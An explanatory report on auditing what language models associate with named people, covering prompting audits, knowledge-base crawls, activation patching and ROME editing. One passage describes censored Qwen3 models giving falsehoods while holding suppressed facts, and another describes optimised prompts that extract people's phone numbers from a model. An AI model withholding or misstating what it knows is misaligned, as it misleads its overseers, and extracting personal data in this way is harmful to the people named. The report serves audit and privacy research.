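# Auditing What a Language Model Associates with a Named Entity by Reading Its Internals

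## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In the process, it learns associations with particular people, organisations, places and things. It links a capital to a country, a novel to its author, and sometimes a private person to a home town. An auditor starts with a name and tries to list what the model associates with it. The usual method is to prompt the model, which means sending it questions and studying the answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have also built tools to read the numbers the model computes while it processes the name. The question is whether reading those numbers gives a more complete and more reliable list than prompting does.

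### Why anyone wants such a list

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT what information it had about him. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, the European privacy group that took up his case, ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of that was true, but ChatGPT correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that has since gained online search. The murder story stopped appearing with search switched on, but Holmen still could not find out whether any of it remained in the model.

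The model may never have associated Holmen with murder. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, describes such outputs as newly generated content rather than copies of wrong training data, and reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has the complaint. A good list of what the model associates with Holmen would show whether murder is among the associations, and it might include only details such as his home town and his children.

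The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it could block output for the man's name but could not correct the date, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed on him. Missing information is also a problem for erasure because, as Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, methods for making a model unlearn facts assume that someone already knows which facts to remove.

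People who oversee AI systems want the list for a different reason: a model may hold facts that its answers leave out or contradict. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two of the Chinese Qwen3 models, which often produce falsehoods about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests or the Uyghurs but occasionally answer correctly. The smaller model's ordinary answers, ten per question, included 26% of the facts on a reference list. After the researchers retrained it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The retraining data contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already.

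### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

Reading a model's internals requires some idea of its parts, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lay out. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so that "Maria Silva" becomes two or more of them. It looks up a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates for each token and adds them to the vector that came in. For token *i* at layer *l*:

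$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here *h* is the token's vector, *a* is the output of the layer's attention part, and *f* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part. Layers add to the vector rather than replace it, so researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position it takes a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. In the sentence "Maria Silva's favourite food is", the vector at "Silva" can therefore reflect "Maria" but not "food". If that vector contains something about pizza, the model added it based on the name alone. The MLP part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns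 the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The learned matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token of a particular input. If the words before "Silva" change, the activation at "Silva" changes too.

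A language model has no entry for Maria Silva that an auditor could look up. What it has learned about her is spread across weights that it also uses for every other name. To find it, the auditor has to run the model on text that contains her name, record the activations and interpret them. If the text is only "My name is Maria Silva" and the activations reveal an association with pizza, that association came from the weights, because the text doesn't mention pizza. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rely on the same reasoning in *Activation Oracles* when they test whether one language model can describe another's activations. The auditor still has to choose the input text, though, and an attribute that appears in the activations for one text may be absent for another.

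### Entities, relations and attributes

Most of this research represents associations as triples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). Staufer applies this scheme to people, using 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, spouse and blood type. In this report, an entity is the particular person, organisation, place or thing that a name refers to. An attribute is the value the model links to the entity under some relation.

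Suppose a developer has trained a model on texts about an invented woman, Maria Silva. In these texts, she comes from Brazil, her favourite food is pizza, her favourite drink is green tea, her favourite sport is badminton, her favourite music is jazz and her favourite board game is Scrabble. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six relations for its own invented people. The model being audited is called the target model, and a perfect audit would return six triples, the first being (Maria Silva, country, Brazil).

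Triples are easy to score, but they leave out some information. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Anna's father was a good cook", which mixes a family relation with a judgement of someone's reputation. An auditor also can't discover relations beyond those chosen for the test, and what worries a real person may well be something that nobody thought to include.

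### What a good audit delivers

Completeness, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the attributes the model holds that the audit finds. Precision is the share of the attributes the audit reports that the model holds. Suppose the model holds six attributes for Maria Silva, and an audit returns Brazil, pizza, jazz, Scrabble and football, four of which are among the six. Completeness is then four out of six, or 67%, and precision is four out of five, or 80%. An auditor can nearly always raise completeness and lower precision by reporting every faint candidate, or do the reverse by reporting only the strongest, so either figure alone is weak evidence that a method works.

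The result should also hold when the prompt is reworded. If "Maria Silva loves to eat" yields pizza and "Maria Silva's favourite dish is" yields feijoada, the auditor has learned more about the prompts than about what the model associates with the name. Staufer and colleagues want audit tools to show how stable a value is across paraphrases, random seeds and settings.

An auditor also needs evidence that the attribute comes from the target model and not from the tool. Some tools for reading activations are themselves language models, and a language model can guess that someone called Maria Silva is Brazilian without using the activations. Li and colleagues therefore test whether a tool conveys privileged information, which an auditor can get from the target model's internals but not by prompting the model. In their experiments on invented people, the tools' answers often came from the tools'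 own knowledge instead.

### What is true, what the model outputs, what it holds

Holmen's case shows how easily the facts about a person, a system's output about him, and what the model associates with him can be confused. Holmen killed nobody. The system once produced a murder story about him, but now that it searches the web, it produces something else. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the model associates with him, and it is not clear that OpenAI can either.

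An audit of associations aims to find the attributes a model associates with a named entity, whether they are true or false. If a real Maria Silva hates pizza but the model links her to pizza, an audit that reports pizza is correct. Scoring the audit against facts about her life would instead measure how accurate the model's associations are.

Outputs are a closer but imperfect guide. Gekhman and colleagues explain that a model's answer can change with the phrasing of the question and the rule for picking each next token, and that a model can generate a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to the right one. They propose instead to measure how a model's scores rank all the plausible answers, averaged over different phrasings of the question. For personal data, Staufer's test is whether the model has learned an association well enough for someone to recover it by running the model.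 This report uses that test as its working definition of "holds". Whether such an attribute counts as a belief depends on further criteria, such as whether the model uses it.

### Why researchers invent people

To compute completeness, an auditor needs the full list of what the model holds, which is what the audit is supposed to produce. No independent copy of that list exists for a real person. Staufer and colleagues show that a list of true facts about the person is a poor substitute, because a correct output can come from a memorised record, an inference based on cues, or a guess at what is common in the population, and it looks the same in each case. In their tests on ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o's predictions were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background, and 28.4% of the time for the others. A correct full date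 of birth is better evidence of memorisation, since a blind guess has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right.

Many people can share a name, and a model's associations with the most famous of them can obscure its associations with the others. Attributes also change over time. If a person is now with their fourth employer, an auditor has to decide whether to count the second as a correct answer.

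For their political questions, Casademunt and colleagues built a reference list of facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers. They sampled 20 answers per question and kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left over 1,500 facts for 90 questions. This is a sensible workaround, but the facts come from a comparable model rather than from Qwen3 itself. When a fact is missing from Qwen3's answers, the list doesn't show whether Qwen3 is suppressing it or never learned it.

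Inventing people removes most of these difficulties. The researcher makes up a person, has a language model write biographies and interviews around the chosen attributes, and trains the target model on them. The researcher then knows what the training data contained, and no other model can have learned it elsewhere. Li and colleagues checked that the training had worked on their most fanciful set of characters. An untrained model recalled almost nothing about them, while the trained one recalled most of the attributes, so the list of attributes in the training data slightly overstates what the model learned.

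Training a model on invented people makes the test less realistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, and found traces of that subject in the activations even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are stronger than those realistic training would leave, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. A tool that detects the link between Maria Silva and pizza in a model trained heavily on her biographies may do much worse with a real person who appeared on three web pages, so results on invented people are probably optimistic.

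### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's methods depend on the access the developer grants. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including weights, activations and the ability to retrain it. They call intermediate levels, such as seeing the probabilities of the output tokens, grey-box access. This report uses slightly different categories: a behavioural audit uses prompts, outputs and output probabilities, and a white-box audit reads or changes weights or activations.

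Casper and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot give a full picture, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. For example, an auditor who never asks about board games will not find an association with Scrabble. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box results necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas an attribute that an auditor reads from an activation might never affect an answer. Both points seem right, so an auditor risks missing associations that matter with the first method and reporting ones that may not matter with the second.

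How much the internals add therefore has to be measured, and the comparison has to be fair to prompting. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark built from models that researchers trained to follow known decision rules, gives the white-box methods and the black-box baseline the same record of questions and answers. When the models' explanations of their decisions were faithful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Access to internals helped only where the tool isolated the features that drove the decision. *Pando* tests decisions rather than associations with names, so it does not answer the question about Maria Silva, but the same standard applies to a white-box audit here, which has to beat a competent behavioural audit on the same budget.

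## What can be learned by prompting

If an auditor asks a model for Maria Silva's favourite food and it answers "pizza", the model may link pizza to her in particular, or it may give that answer for almost anyone. A good behavioural audit has to distinguish these cases. The auditor can supply candidate values and measure how strongly the model favours each one for this name, or give only the name and have the model list whatever it can about her.

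### Scoring candidate values

WikiMem, the dataset and scoring method that Staufer built from the 243 Wikidata properties, uses the candidate approach. Staufer generated a plain sentence for each property, had one language model write 50 paraphrases and another rank them, and kept the ten best. Each property therefore has 11 wordings, such as "Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza" and "The food Maria Silva likes best is pizza". The auditor puts the true value into each sentence, then replaces it in turn with 100 other values of the same type, called counterfactuals.

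For every sentence, the auditor computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how improbable the model finds the text:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(h,v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here *h* is the name, *v* is the value, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ are the tokens up to position *t*, and *T* is the total number of tokens. A token with a probability of 30% adds about 1.2 to the sum, and one with a probability of 2% adds about 3.9.

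Raw NLLs favour values that are common for everybody, so Staufer corrects them with two baselines:

$$s(h,v)=\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the name with a generic subject *h*₀, such as "This person". The second does the same for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe", and takes the average. Staufer sets *α* to 1. The numbers below are illustrative. They cover only the value's own tokens, because the words before the value add the same amount for every value.

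| Value | NLL for "This person" | Mean NLL for similar names | NLL for Maria Silva | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| feijoada | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| sushi | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

For feijoada, a Brazilian stew, the NLL falls by 3.0 between the generic person and Maria Silva. For pizza it falls by 0.8, so feijoada would rank first if the generic person were the only baseline. But names that look like hers also lower the NLL of feijoada by 2.5, which leaves it a score of 0.5. The same names raise the NLL of pizza by 0.2, so pizza ranks first with a score of 1.0. When *α* is 1, as it is here, the generic terms cancel, and the score is the similar names' NLL minus Maria Silva's.

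The auditor repeats the ranking for every wording. Suppose pizza comes first in eight of the 11 wordings. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes WikiMem as counting a fact as memorised when a true value comes first in a majority of wordings, so pizza would pass. Staufer's own results follow a stricter rule, which would reject pizza for failing in even one wording.

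The choice of rule makes a large difference. Staufer tested open models on five properties of 200 people from Wikidata, half of whom had a large web presence. Under the strict rule, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known half and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for the well-known half rose above 80%. For properties with many possible values, chance explains little of this increase, because a value ranked at random among 101 candidates would come first in at least one of 11 wordings at most 11% of the time. Most of the increase must come from the wording, so an auditor who tries only one wording per property will miss many associations.

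A more basic limitation is that WikiMem only checks associations someone has already listed. Its properties include "convicted of", but an auditor checking for Holmen's supposed murder conviction would have to think of murder first. The scoring also looks for true values, so if a false value ranks first, WikiMem records that the model hasn't memorised the fact, even though the model may hold a strong and damaging association. An auditor can fix this by reporting the top candidate whether or not it is true.

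### Finding better prompts

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people prompt a model with some of their own personal details to see whether it produces others. For example, a person gives the model their name and email address and checks whether it completes their phone number. The researchers tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model whose training data included a public collection of text. They extracted the names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people from that collection. On average, the model gave people's true details a higher likelihood than someone else's. Adding a phone number to the prompt made it reproduce the exact email address five times as often.

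Staufer found the opposite with WikiMem, where putting up to four facts about the person before the test sentence lowered memorisation rates in every model. The difference may come from the kind of detail added. A name beside a phone number resembles the contact listing in which the email address originally appeared, while a citizenship and an occupation don't point to any particular document. The effect of extra context therefore needs to be tested for each type of attribute.

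Kim and colleagues also used optimisation to find prompts that no person would write. They trained 20 vectors, placed before an ordinary prompt, on 128 people whose phone numbers they knew, then tested them on 10,000 others. The trained vectors recovered 1.3% of the phone numbers exactly, more than 250 times the 0.0047% that five handwritten templates had recovered. The method isn't a purely behavioural audit, because training the vectors requires access to the model's weights. But the training examples contained nothing about the 10,000 people, so the model must already have been able to produce those numbers, and the handwritten prompts had failed to extract them.

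Some of this carries over to models whose internals the auditor can't access. The researchers replaced the trained vectors with the nearest real words and gave the text to a larger model in the same family. The likelihood of the true phone numbers rose about 16-fold, but exact matches only rose from 14 to 15.

### Auditing commercial models

WikiMem requires the probability of any sentence the auditor chooses, but commercial chat interfaces provide, at most, the probabilities of text that the model itself generates. To work around this, Staufer and Morehouse built LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a browser tool that turns each test into a word-completion task. If Maria Silva lives in Porto, LMP2 sends "Maria Silva lives in Po" and instructs the model to return only the corrected last word. It also sends the sentence with 20 random two-letter beginnings in place of "Po", and it repeats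 everything in five wordings. This takes 105 queries for a property with one true value, or 5,250 for all 50 properties the tool covers.

LMP2 then combines how often the model produced each value with the probability it gave that value, using "This person" as the baseline. If an interface shows no probabilities, each completion counts as one vote. LMP2 also reports a confidence figure, which is high when the results concentrate on a single value. It leaves out WikiMem's correction for similar names, so in the example above it would tend to favour feijoada.

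Staufer and Morehouse audited eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They scored the answers for famous people against Wikidata using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. Grok-3 had the highest mean at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47, and Ministral 8B had the lowest at 0.16. These scores measure how much the models get right about famous people, not what share of the models' associations the tool finds.

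Precision varied widely by property. The larger commercial models exceeded 0.9 on sex or gender, native language and date of birth, but often scored below 0.1 on net worth and step-parents. Strict scoring accounted for some of the errors. GPT-5 answered "Japan" for the residence of the artist Katsushika Hokusai, which counted as wrong because Wikidata lists Uraga, a place in Japan.

Other errors were real, and the tool reported them with high confidence. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. For the websites on which a person has an account, mean confidence was about 0.57 and precision about 0.02. When a model returns the same default for every name, agreement between wordings looks like a stable association. Confidence still carries some information, since it was generally higher for famous people than for invented names. But an auditor should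 run invented names alongside the real one to see which answers are defaults.

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 EU residents each choose three properties and check what GPT-4o produced for their names. The top answer was correct 45% of the time, and accuracy was at least 60% for 11 of the 50 properties. It was 94.4% for sex or gender and 82.9% for sexual orientation, but GPT-4o got only two of 44 dates of birth right and none of 47 heights. Two of the 11 high-accuracy results come from very few participants. One is the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight participants who chose it.

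### Memorised, inferred or guessed

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model memorised the fact, inferred it from the name or guessed. In this study, GPT-4o was much more accurate for participants who thought their name revealed their background, which suggests that it inferred many of its correct answers from the name.

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) isolated that kind of inference by using first names alone, which cannot identify a particular person. The researchers told several models "My name is" followed by one of 900 common names from 30 countries, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and the researchers subtracted the rate for the same questions without a name. In Llama 3, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers favouring the matching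 culture by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. For names from Brazil, Ireland and the Philippines, the change was negative in some models. Because the strength of these inferences varies between groups, an audit based on them will look more accurate for people with certain names.

Memorisation probably contributes too. In the study of EU residents, GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the others. But people are more likely to publish facts that are easy to guess, which may explain some of this gap. Participants said their occupation was online in 25 of 30 cases, but GPT-4o got only two of the 30 right. If it had memorised many records about these people, it should have done better.

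GPT-4o was often right about less common traits, such as blue eyes, but this is weak evidence that it linked blue eyes to the name. Staufer and Morehouse use the finding as their main evidence against simple guessing, since a model that always guessed the most common colour would be wrong about people with blue eyes. LMP2, however, reveals the first two letters of the participant's own answer, and "bl" suggests blue eyes whoever the person is. The random beginnings always contain a vowel, so "bl" appears only when it starts the true answer. Subtracting the result for "This person" should remove some of this advantage, but not necessarily all.

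Staufer and Morehouse argue that where an association comes from matters less to the person concerned than whether the model reliably attaches it to their name. That is reasonable if the person is worried about what others will read, but less helpful if they want to remove the association, since deleting a memorised record won't stop the model from inferring the same thing from the name.

### Shared names and changing facts

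All these tests assume that the name refers to one person. If several people share it, an auditor can add a detail, such as "from Porto" after "Maria Silva", to narrow down which one is meant. Staufer and colleagues note that the model can also draw inferences from that detail. For example, it may suggest port wine as her favourite drink because of the city. The auditor can check for this by giving the same description with an invented name. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the description.

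Facts that change over time create a different problem. Grok-3 named Paramount as the employer of the film director Ida Lupino, while the reference answer was Warner Bros. She had worked for both. Scoring against one current answer would penalise the model for an association it holds. Famous people in the LMP2 audit averaged 1.82 correct values per property, and the smaller models often found one but missed the rest. An audit should therefore keep every value that scores well, with dates where possible, instead of forcing a single answer.

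### Crawling outward from a name

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can have the model propose the relations as well as the values. Cohen, Geva and colleagues developed this method with GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023). They gave the model a name and a few examples, and it generated relations such as "educated at" and "place of birth", then values for each relation. Any value that was an entity became a new starting point, so a crawl from Alan Turing could move on to King's College.

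As safeguards, the researchers had the model rephrase the name and each relation, and they kept a value only if at least two versions of the relation produced it. They also added questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly to the prompt, with "Don't know" as the answer, which taught the model to decline when it was likely to be wrong. On 100 test entities, these measures raised the precision of the first step from 54.6% to 83.3%. Precision here is the share of extracted facts that are true, so a crawl designed this way will tend to suppress false associations, including the kind that harmed Holmen.

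Cohen and colleagues reported the number of verified facts rather than recall, because no complete list of GPT-3's knowledge exists. On 20 entities used during development, the full method found 13.0 verified facts per entity at 88.3% precision. Sampling several answers without the safeguards found 22.2 per entity at 64.9% precision. If GPT-3 holds the facts it got right without the safeguards, the full method found at most about 59% of them.

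Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, simplified the procedure and ran it on a large scale. They asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, as triples. They then had the model identify the named entities in its answers, asked for facts about each one, and continued this way for ten steps. The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced GPTKB, a database of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. GPTKB includes relations that a fixed questionnaire might have missed, such as hobbies (24,000 triples). In a sample checked against web search results, 31% of triples were clearly supported, 61% were plausible and 7% were false.

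Hu and colleagues repeated the request for Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, each of the 52 runs returned about 21 triples, but together they contained 79 different ones. Some were paraphrases, so the real number of facts was smaller, but a single run still missed much of what the model could produce. Another 32 runs returned about 38 triples each. The number of triples in an answer is also a poor guide to how much the model holds about an entity, because the prompt included a suggested number based on the entity's fame, and hundreds of thousands of entities ended up with exactly ten.

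Querying a relation from the other end can reveal more. Of 318,000 triples about spouses in GPTKB, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the opposite direction. An auditor who gets no answer when asking who Maria Silva's husband is might still find her name by asking who his wife is. This works only if the auditor knows his name or the crawl reaches him, which is unlikely for a private person.

Later versions improved the method. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) built a database of similar size from the stronger GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gave every entity a short description to distinguish those that share a name, so that a prompt about Munich specifies either the city or the film. When a name comes up again, the system prompts the model with the triple it came from and the closest existing entries to determine whether the name refers to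 one of them. A manual check of 100 same-name pairs that the system had kept separate found that all were different things. When the system merged different names into one entity, it was wrong 9% of the time. The database has 38.4 million triples, and human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true. As with the earlier versions, no one can say what share of the model's associations it contains.

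One indirect way to judge completeness is to repeat the crawl and compare the results. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on three topics, ten times each, with the randomness of its answers set to zero. Every crawl finished by itself and produced a similar amount of material. But two runs on ancient Babylon shared only a third of all the entities that either run found, and two runs on the German stock index shared 51%. These figures understate the agreement, because exact matching would treat "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as different entities. When close matches in meaning were counted, 58% of the Babylonian entities in one run appeared in another.

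Agreement was worst for obscure entities. In the Babylonian crawls, exact overlap was 51% for the most popular quarter of entities and 22% for those missing from Wikidata. Most people who might request an audit are in the second group. Longer crawls don't solve the problem. The crawls of Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were still running after 96 hours, and most of their output was invented. Giordano and Razniewski found that combining several runs made the results much more stable, but the combined results can still omit an association that every run misses.

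Hu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what the model knows. An auditor can raise that bound by crawling from the name several times with different wordings, then scoring the results against counterfactuals and similar names. The auditor can also score candidates from other sources, which helps with facts that a model ranks correctly but never generates. Measuring how complete the results are still requires target models trained on invented people.

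## Locating a fact with activation patching

Suppose prompting has put pizza on the list for Maria Silva. Activation patching can help the auditor find out whether the answer depends on her name and where in the computation the link appears. The auditor runs the model on two versions of a text, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If copying a single vector restores the answer "pizza", that vector carried information the model uses to produce it.

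### How patching works

The auditor begins with a clean run on "Maria Silva's favourite food is", saves every activation and records the probability of "pizza", say 30%. For the corrupted run, the auditor corrupts the name, usually by adding random noise to the vectors for "Maria" and "Silva" before the first layer, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The probability of "pizza" falls to, say, 10%.

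The auditor then repeats the corrupted run with one change. At a chosen token and layer, the saved activation from the clean run replaces the damaged one, and the model computes the remaining layers as usual. The normalised effect is the share of the lost probability that this patched run recovers:

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

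An effect of 0 means copying the activation changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the original probability. The auditor repeats the patched run for every token and layer, which takes 288 runs for a six-token prompt in a 48-layer model. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Activation copied from the clean run | Probability of "pizza" | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Silva", layer 15 | 26% | 0.80 |
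| "food", layer 15 | 11% | 0.05 |
| "is", layer 15 | 12% | 0.10 |
| "is", layer 45 | 29% | 0.95 |

At layer 15, the vector at "Silva" carries most of the information the model needs to answer "pizza", and the vectors at "food" and "is" carry very little. By layer 45, the information has reached the last token. The high effect there is expected, because the model computes its output from the last token's vector, and restoring that vector near the final layer will restore almost any answer. The high effect at "Silva" is more informative, because the model has not yet processed the words "favourite food" at that position.

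### Causal tracing and the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this procedure to look for where a model stores facts. Their version, called causal tracing, corrupts the subject's name with noise. They tested it on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

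The researchers then restored attention and MLP outputs separately. At the last token of the name, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also restored a clean activation at the name's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between must therefore add something that the lowest layers don't yet contain.

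From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers act as a memory. At the last token of a name, these layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored attributes to it. Attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

To test the idea, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact by altering one matrix. It treats the second of an MLP's two matrices, *W*, as a lookup table that turns a key into a value. The key *k*\* is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the name, averaged over texts with different openings. The value *v*\* is an output vector that Meng and colleagues found by optimisation, and it makes the model produce the new attribute. For example, it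 might make the model give medicine as the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. ROME then replaces *W* with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The formula also keeps the change small for other keys, so that facts about other people mostly survive.

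ROME worked well in Meng and colleagues' own tests, which used 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false attribute a higher probability than the true one for essentially every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true attribute was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored.

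### Tracing does not show where to edit

If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had compared averages, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), checked this one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the normalised effect at several layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and then how well ROME could overwrite the fact at each of those layers.

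The strength of a fact's trace was almost unrelated to how well ROME could edit it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to overwrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the trace raised that to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but ROME could still overwrite them.

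This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the traces to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, so the traces could have explained more. But they added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was on an artificial task that closely imitates causal tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the name in its input.

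Because edits work at nearly every layer, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. The idea behind ROME allows for this. It rests on the observation that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. That paper applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, whose architecture differs from GPT's.

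Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to find which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs. They argue only that where to change the weights is a separate question. An auditor can therefore use a trace as evidence that the vector at "Silva" carries the link to pizza, but not as a guide to which weights to edit to remove it.

### Knowledge neurons

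In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed more specifically that a model stores a fact in a few MLP neurons, typically two to five. A neuron here is one number in the vector between an MLP's two matrices. To find these "knowledge neurons", they scaled each neuron up from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded along the way. Setting the neurons with the highest totals to zero made the correct answer less likely.

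Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The search singled out grammatical neurons about as sharply as factual ones, and both kinds were mostly in the top layers, so the search doesn't pick out anything special to facts.

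The neurons also had less influence than their name suggests. Suppressing them shifted probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often appears before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

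Niu and colleagues then tested whether what ROME changes counts as knowledge. They edited GPT-2 XL to output Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns linking particular expressions, which are too narrow to count as knowledge.

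This is a good argument against calling an edited association knowledge, but it matters less for an audit of associations. The audit tests whether someone can recover pizza from Maria Silva's name by running the model, and a link that works only in that direction is enough. Prompting also reveals one-way links, as with the spouses in GPTKB. A trace for "Maria Silva's favourite food is" covers only that wording and direction, so the auditor has to test "The food Maria Silva likes best is" separately.

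### Recalled, inferred and guessed answers

Prompting often can't show whether a model memorised an attribute, inferred it from how the name looks, or guessed. If these answers arise in different ways inside the model, patching might distinguish them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) tested this on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

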